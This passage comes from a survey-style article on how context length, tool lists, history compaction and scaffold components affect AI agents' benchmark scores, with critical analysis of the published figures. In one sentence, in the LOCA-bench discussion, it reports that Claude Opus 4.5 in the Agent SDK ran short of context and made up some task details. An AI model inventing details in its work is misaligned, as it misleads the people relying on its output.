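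The study also reports that average per-step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. This drop may not mean that new errors became more frequent, because an agent that gets an account balance wrong early on and never corrects it can be wrong at every later step. The scoring used by Sinha and colleagues avoids this problem.

All nine models Mittal tested are small or old by now. The three commercial ones were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Gemini solved the chain task only 20% of the time even with 2 links. The results are therefore weak evidence of how quickly a current model declines.

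### More data for the same task

The opposite approach is to keep the task fixed and give the agent more to read. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) does this with 15 office tasks and simulated versions of services such as email, a calendar and an online shop. In one task, the agent has to find a student's final exams on a course website and in emails and enter them in a spreadsheet. The instruction stays the same as the number of courses and messages grows. The size of each environment is the number of tokens in all the tool results an agent would need to read. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, with 75 runs at each size.

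| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 96,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 45.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2-Medium | 72.0 | 60.0 | 44.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 40.0 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 78.7 | 61.3 | 16.0 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.7 | 38.7 | 13.3 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

These were strong models at the end of 2025, and they all did far worse in the large environments. But the work also grew, even though the instruction stayed the same. With more courses, the agent has to make more calls, compare more records and fill in more rows, and one missed exam is enough to fail the task. Some of the text also exceeded the models' context limits, which were 200,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 and 130,000 for DeepSeek, so the scaffold dropped the oldest text.

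The agents' failures suggest that context did some of the harm. Up to about 96,000 tokens, most agents made more tool calls as the environment grew. Beyond that, the number levelled off, although there was still more to read. One agent had to find certain products in a shop with more than 200. It fetched the first 100, found no match and concluded that there was none. Other agents copied down a wrong value after reading the right one, or ignored a required format. Zeng and colleagues rarely saw such failures in small environments. The agent in the shop failed because it took too few steps, and *r*^*H* doesn't capture that kind of failure.

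They also ran Claude Opus 4.5 with different scaffolds at 128,000 tokens. It completed 34.0% of the tasks with their plain loop of reasoning and tool calls, and 26.7% with Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a ready-made package with extra features. The package encouraged the model to delegate work to subagents (further copies of the model), but the model sometimes started them without the tools they needed. After using up much of its context this way, it had to do the work itself, and it eventually made up some of the details. The difference amounts to about five runs in 75, so chance could also explain it.

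The model did better with programmatic tool calling, where it writes a short program that calls the tools and only the program's final output enters the context. It completed 40.0% of the tasks with the researchers' own version and 49.3% with Anthropic's. When a program fetches every page of a product list, the model doesn't have to read the pages or decide after each one whether to continue, so the gain could come from less context or from fewer decisions.

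### The same length with different contents

*AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models read an agent's records when they don't have to act themselves. A program generated records of an agent trying to identify a hidden item, such as a Pokémon, by looking up attributes with a tool and making guesses. The models then answered questions about the finished records. In one format, the tool returned only the items that matched all the attributes, so a long record contained hundreds of short rounds. In the other, it returned a full list for each attribute, so there were fewer but much longer rounds. The table gives GPT-4.1's accuracy on records of about 128,000 tokens. The third column gives the researchers' estimate of how much text the model must search to find the evidence for one answer.

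| Format | Question about | Tokens to go through | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many short rounds | Feedback on guesses | 2,044 | 47.3 |
| Many short rounds | Tool output | 3,041 | 36.0 |
| Few dense rounds | Feedback on guesses | 536 | 68.2 |
| Few dense rounds | Tool output | 11,440 | 25.3 |

At the same total length, accuracy ranged from 25% to 68%, so the length of an agent's context is a poor predictor of how much it will hurt performance. Dense tool output was the hardest to use. Part of the difference between the rows is because questions about tool output and feedback are different tasks, but accuracy also changed with the format when the kind of question stayed the same. A long tool result lowered accuracy much less when the model could skip it than when it had to search it.

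Length still affected performance when the contents were all in one format. GPT-4.1 fell below 30% on records of a million tokens, while Grok 4.1 stayed above 50% even at two million. The models didn't produce the records, so their own earlier errors can't have caused any of the decline.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews an experiment on web agents that comes closer to real work. Agents that completed 40 to 50% of tasks with a short history completed less than 10% when the same tasks came in the middle of a longer history, even though the information they needed was still there. The work required was the same, so the longer history must have caused the drop. The agents mostly lost track of their goal and repeated actions that made no progress, so the added context did harm partly by adding steps.

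### Current models

*ProgramDistill* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on current models. It tested coding agents by asking them to restore features that had been removed from working web applications. The agents could use an intact copy of the application but couldn't see its code. A task's depth is the number of features to restore in a chain where each depends on the one before, such as creating a card on a project board and then editing it. From depth 1 to depth 8, GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell from 100% to 64% and Claude Opus 5's from 96% to 32%.

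Opus 5 succeeded in far fewer of the deep tasks than the 72% (0.96^8) expected if it restored each of the eight features independently, with the same 96% success rate as for a single feature. The features in deep tasks may be harder, the repairs may interfere with one another, or the growing context may make each repair less reliable.

In the records of the runs, Kim and colleagues also found that the agents' effort didn't keep up with the amount of work. As the tasks got deeper, the agents examined the intact copy much less per feature. GPT-6 Astra, the most successful agent, examined it most and made the fewest edits. Accumulated context may have discouraged the agents from looking, since Zeng and colleagues also saw agents stop exploring too early in large environments. But an agent could also spread its effort too thinly over eight features for reasons unrelated to context.

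For the strongest models of 2026, the additional work in a long task may account for more of the decline than context length does, since adding 10,000 tokens of irrelevant text to a single step hardly changed GPT-5.5's average accuracy. This is uncertain because an agent's own history isn't irrelevant text, and the drop in success from depth 1 to depth 8 doesn't by itself show which factor is responsible. There is good evidence that context itself harmed the models of 2024 and 2025, through their earlier errors, dense tool output and lost goals. It is less certain how much of this harm remains, since reasoning protected Qwen3 from its own wrong totals but didn't protect o3 from its own wrong assumptions.

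A more decisive experiment would take a current agent in the middle of a real task and vary only its history. Copies of the agent would have the same work left to do, but some would continue from a short, correct history, others from a long, correct one, and others from one with planted errors. Sinha and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2025, but only with sums.

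## Showing the agent fewer tools and less text

A scaffold can give an agent access to 100 tools without putting all 100 definitions in the model's context. It can load most definitions only when the agent needs them, and can also keep tool results and old history out of the context. Each method removes text that might confuse the model, but may also remove something the agent needs.

### Shortlists and tool search

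The simplest method is a shortlist. Before the model reads a request, a search program ranks all the tools by how well they match it, and the scaffold shows the model only the best few. The list is fixed at the start, so if the invoice-repair agent discovers at step 12 that it needs to read the deployment log and has no tool for that, it can't add one.

Anthropic's tool search lets the model itself search for tools at any point in the run. The developer submits all the tool definitions but marks most for deferred loading. At first, the model sees only a search tool, which takes about 500 tokens, and any tools the developer keeps visible. When the model searches, the software adds the full definitions of the matching tools, typically three to five, to the context. These come after the existing text, which avoids the extra cost that Bolin associates with changing the tool list during a run.

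Anthropic published these before-and-after figures in November 2025 for tool search and for a second feature, calling tools from code.

| Feature | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool search | Accuracy, Claude Opus 4 | 49.0% | 74.0% |
| Tool search | Accuracy, Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.5% | 88.1% |
| Tool search | Tokens in context, example with 50+ tools | 77,000 | 8,700 |
| Calling tools from code | Accuracy, internal knowledge retrieval | 25.6% | 28.5% |
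| Calling tools from code | Accuracy, GAIA (research questions) | 46.5% | 51.2% |
| Calling tools from code | Average tokens, complex research tasks | 43,588 | 27,297 |

Tool search removed about half of Opus 4's failures and about two fifths of Opus 4.5's. Opus 4.5 did better with every tool visible than Opus 4 did with tool search, so the newer model reduced the harm from a large tool set without any change to the scaffold.

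These are Anthropic's internal tests of its own feature, and the company doesn't report how many tasks or tools they included. Tool search both shortens the input by tens of thousands of tokens and reduces the number of tools the model has to choose from, so the gain could come from either change.

Tool search may not remove the tools that do the most harm. If the invoice-repair agent searches for a way to run the tests, the search will probably return both test runners, since both match. The agents in Δτ-Bench also searched for their tools, and most of what they found was unnecessary.

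The model also needs to be told that there are tools to search for. Anthropic recommends using the system prompt to list the kinds of tools available, and writing clear tool names and descriptions because the search relies on them. It expects tool search to help less when there are fewer than ten tools, when the definitions are short, or when the agent uses every tool in most sessions. In those cases the search adds a step but saves little.

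### Calling tools from code

Tool search reduces the amount of text from tool definitions but not from tool results. To keep the results out of the context, a scaffold can let the model write a program that calls the tools. In the travel budget example, the model writes a short Python script that fetches the expenses of all 20 team members and compares each person's total with their limit. The script runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment for executing code, and pauses whenever it needs a result from a tool. The result goes to the script, and the model sees only what the script prints at the end, which is the names of the people who overspent.

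The model also takes fewer steps and doesn't have to add up hundreds of expense lines itself. Accuracy rose by only 3 to 5 points in Anthropic's tests, although Zeng and colleagues saw a larger gain with Claude Opus 4.5 in LOCA-bench.

The drawback is that the model has to decide what matters before it has seen the data. If one of the 2,000 expense lines is a hotel bill entered twice, a person reading the lines might notice, but a script that only adds them up could wrongly report the employee as over budget. Anthropic therefore expects less benefit in tasks where the model should see and reason about all the intermediate results.

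More text can also help with tool calls. Anthropic's third feature adds sample calls to a tool's definition, for instance to show that dates are written as 2024-11-06. The samples make the definition longer, but in internal tests they raised accuracy on complex parameters from 72% to 90%. Ghoshal and colleagues similarly found that better descriptions corrected many of the wrong arguments in GPT-5's tool calls.

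### Measuring a shortlist

If an agent needs one tool, its chance of choosing correctly is the probability that the list includes that tool, multiplied by the probability that the agent selects it when it is there. Lengthening the list tends to raise the first probability and lower the second, as with retrieved passages.

Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, propose a measure of how selective a list is, called bits-over-random. It compares the coverage of the list with the coverage that a random list of the same length would have:

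bits-over-random = log2(P_obs / P_rand)

P_obs is the share of requests for which the list includes the right tool. P_rand is the same share for tools drawn at random, which is *K*/*N* if there is one right tool and the list shows *K* of *N* tools. A score of 0 means the search does no better than chance, and each additional bit doubles the ratio of P_obs to P_rand.

For example, a search of a 500-tool library might always include the right tool in its list. If the list has 3 tools, P_rand is 3/500, or 0.006, and the score is log2(1/0.006), or 7.4 bits. If the list has 100 tools, P_rand is 0.2, and the score is log2(1/0.2), or 2.3 bits. Both lists have perfect coverage, but the longer one scores lower because a random list of 100 tools would include the right one a fifth of the time.

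If a longer list doesn't improve coverage, each doubling of its length lowers the score by one bit. A list twice as long needs twice the coverage to get the same score, which is impossible if coverage already exceeds 50%. The measure is therefore strongly biased toward short lists. In the library of 500, a list of 3 that includes the right tool only 60% of the time scores 6.6 bits, even though an agent given that list is certain to fail on the other 40% of requests. A list of 100 that includes the right tool 95% of the time scores 2.2.

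According to Repantis and colleagues, even a perfect search can score close to zero when the tool library is small and several tools would suit the request. If 10 of 50 tools are suitable, a random list of 20 includes at least one of them 99.7% of the time, so no search can do much better. This calculation counts a list as successful if it has any suitable tool, so it doesn't apply to a task that needs several particular tools, or to one like the invoice repair, where only one of two similar test runners checks the right code.

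The measure also does not capture how the model responds to the list. A model that perfectly ignored surplus tools would do better with 100 tools than with 3 if the longer list had better coverage, regardless of the difference in bits.

### The test with Claude Sonnet 4.6

In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis and colleagues used bits-over-random to train a small program that decides how many tools to show for each request. The program goes down the ranked list one tool at a time and decides whether to stop or continue based on how well each tool matches. If the tools chosen so far include the right one when it stops, the program receives the number of bits as its reward, which is larger when fewer tools are shown.

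They then tested whether the resulting lists helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose the right function. The test used 120 requests and a library of 370 functions, some with names as similar as calculate_triangle_area and calc_area_triangle. Claude had to pick exactly one function from each list. When the list included the right function, Claude chose it 93.1% of the time with the variable-length lists, which averaged 2.2 functions, and 87.1% of the time with a fixed list of five.

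These two percentages exclude requests whose list lacked the right function, which happened more often with the variable lists. The table gives the full results. "Variable, other reward" is a program trained with a reward that falls, by a fixed formula, as the list gets longer. The last column is the bits-over-random formula applied to the coverage and average length of each list.

| List | Average length | Coverage | Correct choice if shown | Correct choice overall | Bits |
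|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One function | 1.0 | 65.0% | 100.0% | 65.0% | 7.9 |
| Variable, other reward | 1.7 | 72.8% | 94.3% | 68.6% | 7.3 |
| Variable, bits reward | 2.2 | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% | 7.0 |
| Five functions | 5.0 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% | 6.0 |

The fixed list of five did best over all requests, with 88 correct choices out of 120 against 86 for the variable lists. A difference of two could easily be chance, so the test doesn't show that five is better than 2.2. But it also doesn't support the claim that the shorter lists help overall. Ranking the four methods by bits gives the exact reverse of ranking them by correct choices, which is a serious problem for a measure meant to help developers choose list length.

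Another weakness of comparing 93.1% with 87.1% is that the two figures cover different requests. A short list includes the right function mainly when the search program has ranked it first, and those requests tend to be easier for Claude too. On the 78 requests where the right function ranked first, every list included it, and Claude chose it 96.2% of the time with the variable lists and 94.9% of the time with lists of five functions, a difference of one request.

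The gap was widest on the 23 requests where the right function ranked second to fifth. Claude chose it 76.8% of the time with the variable lists and 60.9% with the fixed list of five, again counting only lists that included it. But the variable lists included it only 62.3% of the time, while the fixed list always did. Overall, Claude got about 11 of the 23 requests right with the variable lists and 14 with the fixed list.

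A repeat of the test with a better search program gave scores of 96.1% and 84.6%. If coverage was the same as in the paper's earlier test of that program (85.0% and 97.5%, respectively), multiplying each score by its coverage would give overall figures of 81.7% and 82.5%, another near tie.

Distractors made it harder for Claude to choose the right tool, even in a list of five. But shortening the list to remove them lost about as many correct choices as it gained. It also saved little context, since five definitions take up only about 1,000 tokens. The test doesn't cover lists of 50 or 100 tools, which could cause much more confusion and use many more tokens.

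Variable lists look more useful at that scale. In a version of the program trained to search further down the ranking, the lists averaged 7.4 functions and had 90.3% coverage, compared with 90.8% for a fixed list of 50. The benefit depends on the quality of the search. In another library, a keyword search put the right tool first for only a third of requests, partly because the tools had names unrelated to the questions, such as reflect_notes for questions about time dilation. With such a poor ranking, the program showed 81 of 100 tools on average.

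### Summarising the history

An agent's own history is harder to shorten than its tool list, because much of it was useful when the agent produced it. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how repeated compaction affects agents in AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates applications such as email. Whenever the context exceeded 4,096 tokens, the scaffold shortened the history, including what it had already shortened. The table shows the percentage of successful runs across 168 tasks, each attempted twice. OpenClaw is an open-source agent whose summary-writing instructions the researchers adapted.

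| Treatment of the history | MiniMax-M3, all tasks | MiniMax-M3, hard tasks | Kimi-K2.7-Code, all tasks | Kimi-K2.7-Code, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept in full | 85.7 | 75.4 | 82.7 | 77.8 |
| Only the latest part kept | 63.7 | 33.3 | 58.3 | 27.8 |
| Summary, OpenClaw's instructions | 71.4 | 60.3 | 46.1 | 25.4 |
| Summary, tuned instructions | 77.1 | 63.5 | 84.5 | 72.2 |

Both models, released in mid-2026, did much worse and were less consistent with OpenClaw's instructions than with the full history. The share of tasks that MiniMax-M3 solved in both runs fell from 77.4% with the full history to 59.5% with the summaries.

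The loss of facts can't fully explain this, because an agent in AppWorld can look up most things again, while the agent in Mittal's compressed runs could not recover an earlier operation. Min and colleagues argue that the summaries obscured where the agent was in the task. To test this, they stopped MiniMax-M3 at 590 compaction points and let it continue from the same application state with either the recent history word for word or the new summary. With the summary, the agent's first action ran into an error about 11 percentage points more often, and the agent repeated more of its earlier calls in the next few actions. In one case, the summary got a variable name wrong, so the agent's code failed.

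Agents with summaries also had trouble stopping. Min and colleagues asked the model several times for its next action at the point where a run had ended. With a budget of about 2,000 tokens, it ended the run 45% of the time with the summary, 67% with the full history and 77% with only the latest part of the history. A summary that lists past progress and future plans may suggest that work remains.

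This experiment comes close to separating the effect of accumulated context from that of the remaining work, because the agent faced the same task from the same point and only its history differed. In this case, the agent did better with the longer history.

But the 4,096-token budget is about a fiftieth of the 200,000 tokens at which coding agents often compact their history. An agent with the larger budget would compact far less often and could write a much longer summary. The full histories in AppWorld were also short enough for a current model to handle easily. The study therefore shows that compaction can do considerable harm, but it doesn't show that an agent should keep a history of several hundred thousand tokens.

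Much of the harm seems avoidable if the instructions are tuned. Min and colleagues took 12 of the compaction points, had the model write three summaries for each, and counted the errors and repeated calls that followed each summary. A language model then compared the best and worst summaries and rewrote the instructions. The new instructions, developed with MiniMax-M3, raised Kimi-K2.7-Code's score from 46.1% to 84.5%. That is slightly above its score with the full history, but the difference is six runs in 336 and could be chance. On hard tasks, both models still did better with the full history.

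Compaction can also fail because the requested summary length doesn't fit the context budget. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run for a command-line agent in which 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed for this reason, and the scaffold fell back on a short fragment of the history. The agents repeated work, the average run grew from 22 turns to 30, and more runs reached the time limit. Training still produced runs and scores, so the failure wasn't obvious, and someone looking only at the scores could have concluded that the model was bad at long tasks.

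### When a longer history helps

In ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), agents work for 12 hours on tasks in areas such as software engineering, scientific data analysis and formal mathematics. They can submit their work repeatedly and receive feedback. One experiment ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 of the tasks with two different context limits, 200,000 tokens and 1 million tokens before compaction. In both setups, the agent could also keep notes and other files outside the context, in the same kind of workspace.

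The version with the larger window scored higher throughout. It led by 5.8 points out of 100 after 2 hours and by 4.4 after 12. For comparison, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were only 2.9 points apart after 12 hours on the full set of 134 tasks. A run that is ahead after 2 hours usually stays ahead, so the leads at successive times aren't independent evidence, but a gap of this size across 42 tasks suggests a real benefit.

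This may be because the agent used details that a summary would have left out, such as why an earlier attempt failed. Or it may be because the agent went through fewer compactions of the kind Min and colleagues studied, and so suffered less from them. Either way, the additional text helped more than it harmed. It was a record of the agent's own work on the task, which is more likely to be useful than the definitions of 95 tools the agent never calls.

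A related experiment ran Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks for 12 hours, either continuously or as six separate 2-hour runs, of which only the best result counted. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the separate runs 36.1. Each separate run started without the files or context from earlier runs, so the difference measures the value of all the accumulated work, not just the context.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

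How a scaffold manages history can matter far more than it did in EdgeBench. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which cost $26,000, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which cost $19,000.

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward notes it chose to keep. It must decide during play which observations will matter later, and anything it doesn't write down is lost. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts the conversation when it gets long. The model can therefore build on its earlier reasoning, including ideas it tried and rejected.

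The two harnesses thus differ in at least two ways: whether they keep the model's reasoning and how they shorten a long history. How much each difference contributed can't be determined from the two scores. The harnesses also differ in how well they suit the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, while the adapter uses OpenAI's own methods.

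OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* gives a similar account of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The harness discarded the model's reasoning and cut off the oldest part of the history as the conversation grew, and OpenAI blames both for the model's difficulty in learning during a game. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained and long conversations summarised, so a harness that does neither makes them work under unfamiliar conditions. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but its explanation agrees with Pai and Xian's MD5 experiment, in which deleting or moving an OpenAI model's reasoning made the agent fail.

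The adapter compacts long conversations, but it also keeps reasoning that the Standard harness leaves out, so the 37-point gain isn't evidence that less text is better. The lower cost doesn't show that the model read less either, since an agent that understands a game sooner needs fewer moves to finish it.

Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% on ARC-AGI-3 without a specialised harness. NVIDIA claims 100% for the same model in its own agent system. In *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, Strands Agents claims 99.95% with a harness that let the agent manage its own context. Both of these higher scores are self-reported. The Strands agent also had a command line and tools for searching and editing files, so its gain may come partly from having more tools.

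## Whether adding components to a scaffold lowers scores

An experimenter has to switch one scaffold's components on and off to find out what each contributes. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores don't isolate the effect of any single component.

Monotonicity holds for a scaffold's components if, for every set of components *C* and every component *s* outside it,

score(*C* with *s* added) ≥ score(*C*)

A single harmful addition breaks monotonicity, although the full scaffold may still come out best if a later addition makes up for the loss.

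Whether a component raises or lowers scores can also depend on the scaffold's other components. Suppose the invoice-repair agent is instructed to review its work after every edit. If it can't run the tests, it may abandon a correct fix, which lowers its success rate. Adding a test runner makes the same instruction helpful, because the agent then reviews its work by running the tests and catches wrong fixes. A developer who tried the instruction only on the agent without a test runner would discard it, even though it helps when the agent can run tests.

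### All 32 combinations of five components

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested every combination of five components. Each is a short paragraph in the system prompt:

- planning tells the model to plan before each action;
- tool use describes three commands, for searching, looking up a keyword and submitting the answer;
- memory tells it to keep track of what it has found and what is missing;
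- structured reasoning asks for the evidence, the gaps in it and the next step;
- reflection asks after each result whether it helped.

Each of the five components can be on or off, which gives 2^5 = 32 scaffolds. Liu tested scaffolds on 100 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, and 100 from GSM8K. The HotpotQA score, F1, measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1. The GSM8K score is the share of correct answers. Liu ran all 32 scaffolds with the two Llama models below, but only eight with Claude Haiku 4.5.

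| Model and benchmark | Tool use alone | Best combination | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA (mean of ten runs) | 0.233 | 0.233 (tool use alone) | 0.177 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.220 | 0.430 (tool use, structured reasoning, reflection) | 0.240 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, HotpotQA | 0.369 | 0.441 (tool use, reflection) | 0.372 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HotpotQA | 0.396 | 0.398 | 0.398 |

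Liu calls the first gap a 32% degradation, but the full scaffold's score of 0.177 is 24% below the 0.233 for tool use alone. The 32% is the gap as a percentage of the full scaffold's lower score. The gaps of 79% on GSM8K and 19% for the 70B model are calculated the same way, and correspond to drops of 44% and 16%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap is under 1%.

Much of the harm on GSM8K came from planning. An agent with the other four components scored 42%, and adding planning cut this to 24%. This may be because the model had at most four steps and 256 tokens per step, so writing out a plan left less room to act or calculate. Planning might help on a task with 50 steps, and Liu acknowledges that longer tasks could show a different pattern.

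The study treated all the tools as one component, so it doesn't test whether an agent can have too many tools. That component was by far the most useful. On HotpotQA with the 8B model, scaffolds with it averaged 0.204 and those without it averaged 0.043, partly because only the tool-use paragraph contained instructions for submitting an answer.

### How much could be luck

Liu reports that in every setting, some smaller combination matched or beat the full scaffold. This would probably happen even if the components made no difference. If all 16 combinations that include tool use were equally good, the full one would score highest in only one of every 16 experiments on average.

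Picking the highest-scoring of many combinations also exaggerates its lead. With 100 questions and a true accuracy of 33%, a score is typically off by about 5 points. If the errors were independent, the highest of 15 equally good combinations would score about 8 points too high on average. This effect is too small to explain the 19-point gap on GSM8K, but it could explain the 0.069 gap for the 70B model. In Liu's own test, a difference that large had a 13% probability of arising by chance.

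The 8B result on HotpotQA is more secure. Tool use alone beat the full scaffold in eight of ten runs, and the difference remains statistically significant without the run in which tool use first stood out. Liu lists ten-run averages for ten expanded scaffolds, and all of them scored below tool use alone, six by more than chance would easily explain. Adding components can therefore lower this small model's scores on this benchmark.

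It is harder to establish that an effect changes sign. Liu found many such changes, but in single runs. The table compares the effects in a single run with those in the ten-run averages, both calculated from Liu's HotpotQA scores for the 8B model.

| Component added | Already present | One run | Mean of ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured reasoning | Tool use | −0.067 | −0.018 |
| Structured reasoning | Tool use, reflection | +0.059 | +0.027 |
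| Reflection | Tool use | −0.072 | −0.040 |
| Reflection | Tool use, structured reasoning | +0.054 | +0.005 |
| Reflection | Tool use, structured reasoning, planning | +0.107 | −0.011 |

The largest gain, in the last row, turned into a small loss. Structured reasoning still seems to lower scores without reflection and raise them with reflection, but the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

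Liu concludes that developers can't rely on adding components one at a time, because a component's effect can change sign and they might stop too early. Liu gives GSM8K as an example, saying that every single addition to tool use lowers the score, but in Liu's results adding reflection raises it from 22% to 33%. Adding structured reasoning next gives the best combination, at 43%, so a developer who added one component at a time would have found it.

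### Was the longer prompt to blame?

Liu tested whether the extra length caused the losses by replacing the components with meaningless padding of the same length. Scaffolds with two and four real components scored 0.198 and 0.177, while the padded prompts scored 0.031 and 0.024. Liu concludes that scores depend on the prompt's content rather than its length.

The comparison doesn't show this. The padded prompts scored below the bare model's 0.047, while every scaffold with tool use scored at least 0.142, so the padding seems to have replaced the tool instructions too. The low scores only confirm that an agent needs instructions for its tools. A better control would keep the tool-use paragraph and replace the other four with padding. A score near 0.233 would then mean that the content of those four paragraphs causes the loss, and a drop to 0.177 would mean that their length does.

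Liu's conclusion is probably still right. The four paragraphs total fewer than 1,200 characters, or roughly 300 tokens, while Du and colleagues measured length effects in the same model with thousands of tokens.

### Minimal and full scaffolds with newer models

The gap shrinks from the 8B model to Claude Haiku 4.5, which suggests that more capable models cope better with surplus instructions. Tests of finished scaffolds with stronger models gave mixed results. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 82 tasks modelled on the work of a research intern, such as identifying a paper's core contribution or setting up an experiment. It compared Mini-SWE-Agent, which has a single command-line tool, with two scaffolds that have many features, Claude Code and Hermes Agent. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with each of the three models that were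 run in all three scaffolds.

| Model | Mini-SWE-Agent | Hermes Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 59.8 | 61.4 | 56.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.8 | 58.1 | 56.1 |

With Opus 4.7, the minimal scaffold completed 56 tasks, Hermes Agent 53 and Claude Code 51. Differences of three to five tasks could easily be due to chance. Hermes Agent beat the minimal scaffold with the other two models. Wang and colleagues ran five of their models in Claude Code and at least one other scaffold. Claude Code did worst with all five, so it may have a small disadvantage on these tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that a minimal scaffold distracts a strong model less, but they didn't test this by removing features from Claude Code. In LOCA-bench, Anthropic's packaged scaffold also did worse than a plain loop, and the cause is similarly uncertain.

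The fuller scaffolds did better on software repairs. The survey by Guo and colleagues collects scores on SWE-bench Verified, shown here as percentages of issues resolved.

| Model | Mini-SWE-Agent | Best fuller open-source scaffold | Developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8 | 63.2 | 63.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9 | 72.4 | 72.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8 | 77.6 | 80.9 |

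The minimal scaffold scored lowest with every model, but the gap between it and the developer's scaffold shrank from about 11 points to 4. Newer models may depend less on the scaffold. Different settings may also explain some of the change, since Opus 4.5 scored 74.4% in the minimal scaffold when it reasoned less.

OpenAI reported in February 2026 that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems, and that many of the problems they failed had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI now rates the benchmark as flawed. A model that has memorised a fix needs little help from its scaffold, so memorisation could also have narrowed the gap.

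The choice of scaffold matters more on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents complete tasks through a command line. Among 20 models with results in at least three scaffolds, Guo and colleagues found a median gap of 13.6 points between a model's best and worst scores. Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 58.0% in Claude Code to 76.4% in Meta-Harness, and GPT-5 ranged from 33.9% in Mini-SWE-Agent to 49.6% in OpenAI's command-line agent. More input text didn't always go with lower scores. With Opus 4.6, Meta-Harness used a median of 755,000 input tokens per attempt and scored higher than a scaffold called Terminus 2, which used 79,400 and scored 62.9%.

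A component that supplies new evidence can be worth its cost. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) describes a scaffold that writes tests to reproduce a bug, runs them, and uses the results to guide the repair. Across several models, it resolved an average of 75.7% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, 2.0 points more than Mini-SWE-Agent. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, it resolved 59.4% against Mini-SWE-Agent's 50.5%, at a cost of $0.64 per issue instead of $0.52. SWE-Doctor's developers ran this comparison themselves, but the gain is plausible because a test that reproduces the bug gives an agent information that the bug report may lack.

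Dang, Dao and Jiang (2026), in *Open, Reliable, and Collective*, found that adding the same scaffold could raise one model's scores and lower another's. They ran two OpenAI models on 15 benchmarks, both without tools and in OctoTools, an agent with 13 tools. The agent raised the average score of the weaker model, GPT-4o mini, from 42.2 to 45.8, but lowered that of GPT-5 mini from 73.5 to 71.1. GPT-5 mini's scores fell on visual puzzles, maths, science and medicine, but rose from 21.4 to 46.0 on GAIA, which often requires looking things up.

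A different collection of 42 tools raised GPT-5 mini's average in the same agent to 75.8, above its score without tools. This doesn't show that 42 tools are better than 13, because the experimenters chose a subset of the 42 for each task and many of the tools were new.

None of these comparisons directly tests whether adding components to a single scaffold lowers its score. Claude Code has 42 more tools than Mini-SWE-Agent, but it also has different prompts, context management and stopping rules. A full scaffold may also score low because of one badly written component, which a developer could fix without removing anything.

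### Issues that several scaffolds solve together

Scaffolds with similar scores may solve different problems. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five open-source scaffolds, all reported to use GPT-4o, on the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite. Together they solved 184 issues, but only 52 were solved by every scaffold, and the best scaffold solved 147. Hao and colleagues attribute its failure on the other 37 to its design, since the same model solved them in another scaffold.

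Chance could produce the same pattern. Suppose one scaffold has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 issues in any run. It solves about 50 in a single run, but over five runs it solves about 97 at least once and only about 3 every time. A fair test would compare five scaffolds run once each with the best scaffold run five times, but *ReCreate* does not report this comparison.

Running the same scaffold several times can solve many more issues than running it once. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of one scaffold with GPT-4 on the same 300 issues. A single run solved an average of 17.9%, or about 54 issues, while five runs between them solved 31.3%, or 94 issues, about 75% more. In *ReCreate*, the five scaffolds together solved 25% more issues than the best one and 50% to 61% more than the average one. Repetition alone could therefore account for the 37 extra issues. The comparison is rough,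 because a scaffold that already solves half the issues has less room to improve.

*Diversity Empowers Intelligence* (2024) adds the missing control by comparing ten different agents with ten runs of single agents, again on SWE-bench Lite. Together, the ten agents solved twice as many issues as one of them did on average. At least one single agent also doubled its count over ten runs, but different agents still solved more distinct issues than repeated runs did. So different scaffolds probably solve somewhat different issues, although if the agents also used different models, part of the difference is due to the models.

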